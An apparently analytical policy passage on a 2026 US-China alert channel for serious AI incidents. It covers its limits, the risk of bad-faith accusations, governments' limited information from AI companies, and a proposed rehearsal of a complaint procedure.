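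The summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). In mid-November the U.S. and Chinese governments were still developing the alert channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). They also planned to exchange advice on testing advanced models.

According to the Azerbaijani news agency Report, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said that each country would use the channel to notify the other quickly of serious incidents involving its own models. Governments would therefore use it to report their own problems rather than to accuse each other. The announcements set no limit on computing power, and they mention no deadline for replies, no inspections and no way to settle a disagreement.

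The channel could still be a good place to ask a first question privately. If American satellites showed an unexplained data centre in western China, Washington could ask about it there before accusing China publicly. But a bad-faith accuser could later point to its question and claim that it had received no proper answer, as Russia did in 2022. Both sides should therefore keep a record of each question and reply, and agree on when either may publish it.

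An innocent government might not know the answer. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, argues that leading companies in the United States and China do not yet give their governments the information the channel would need. No American federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. In China, several agencies share responsibility, and many of the best experts work at institutes that cannot demand access to companies' most advanced models. If Beijing or Washington took two weeks to find out what a company had used its chips for, the other government could wrongly conclude that it was hiding something.

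A binding procedure still looks distant. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination on safety, but Trump opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, though The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. Three days before the meeting, the United States restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China opposed the move, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

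The two governments could rehearse part of a complaint procedure without signing a treaty. Each could send the other five numbered questions about a made-up incident at a real data centre and see whether it received usable answers within five days. Each government would learn whether it could get answers from its own companies in time, and the exercise would reveal little about either country's models.
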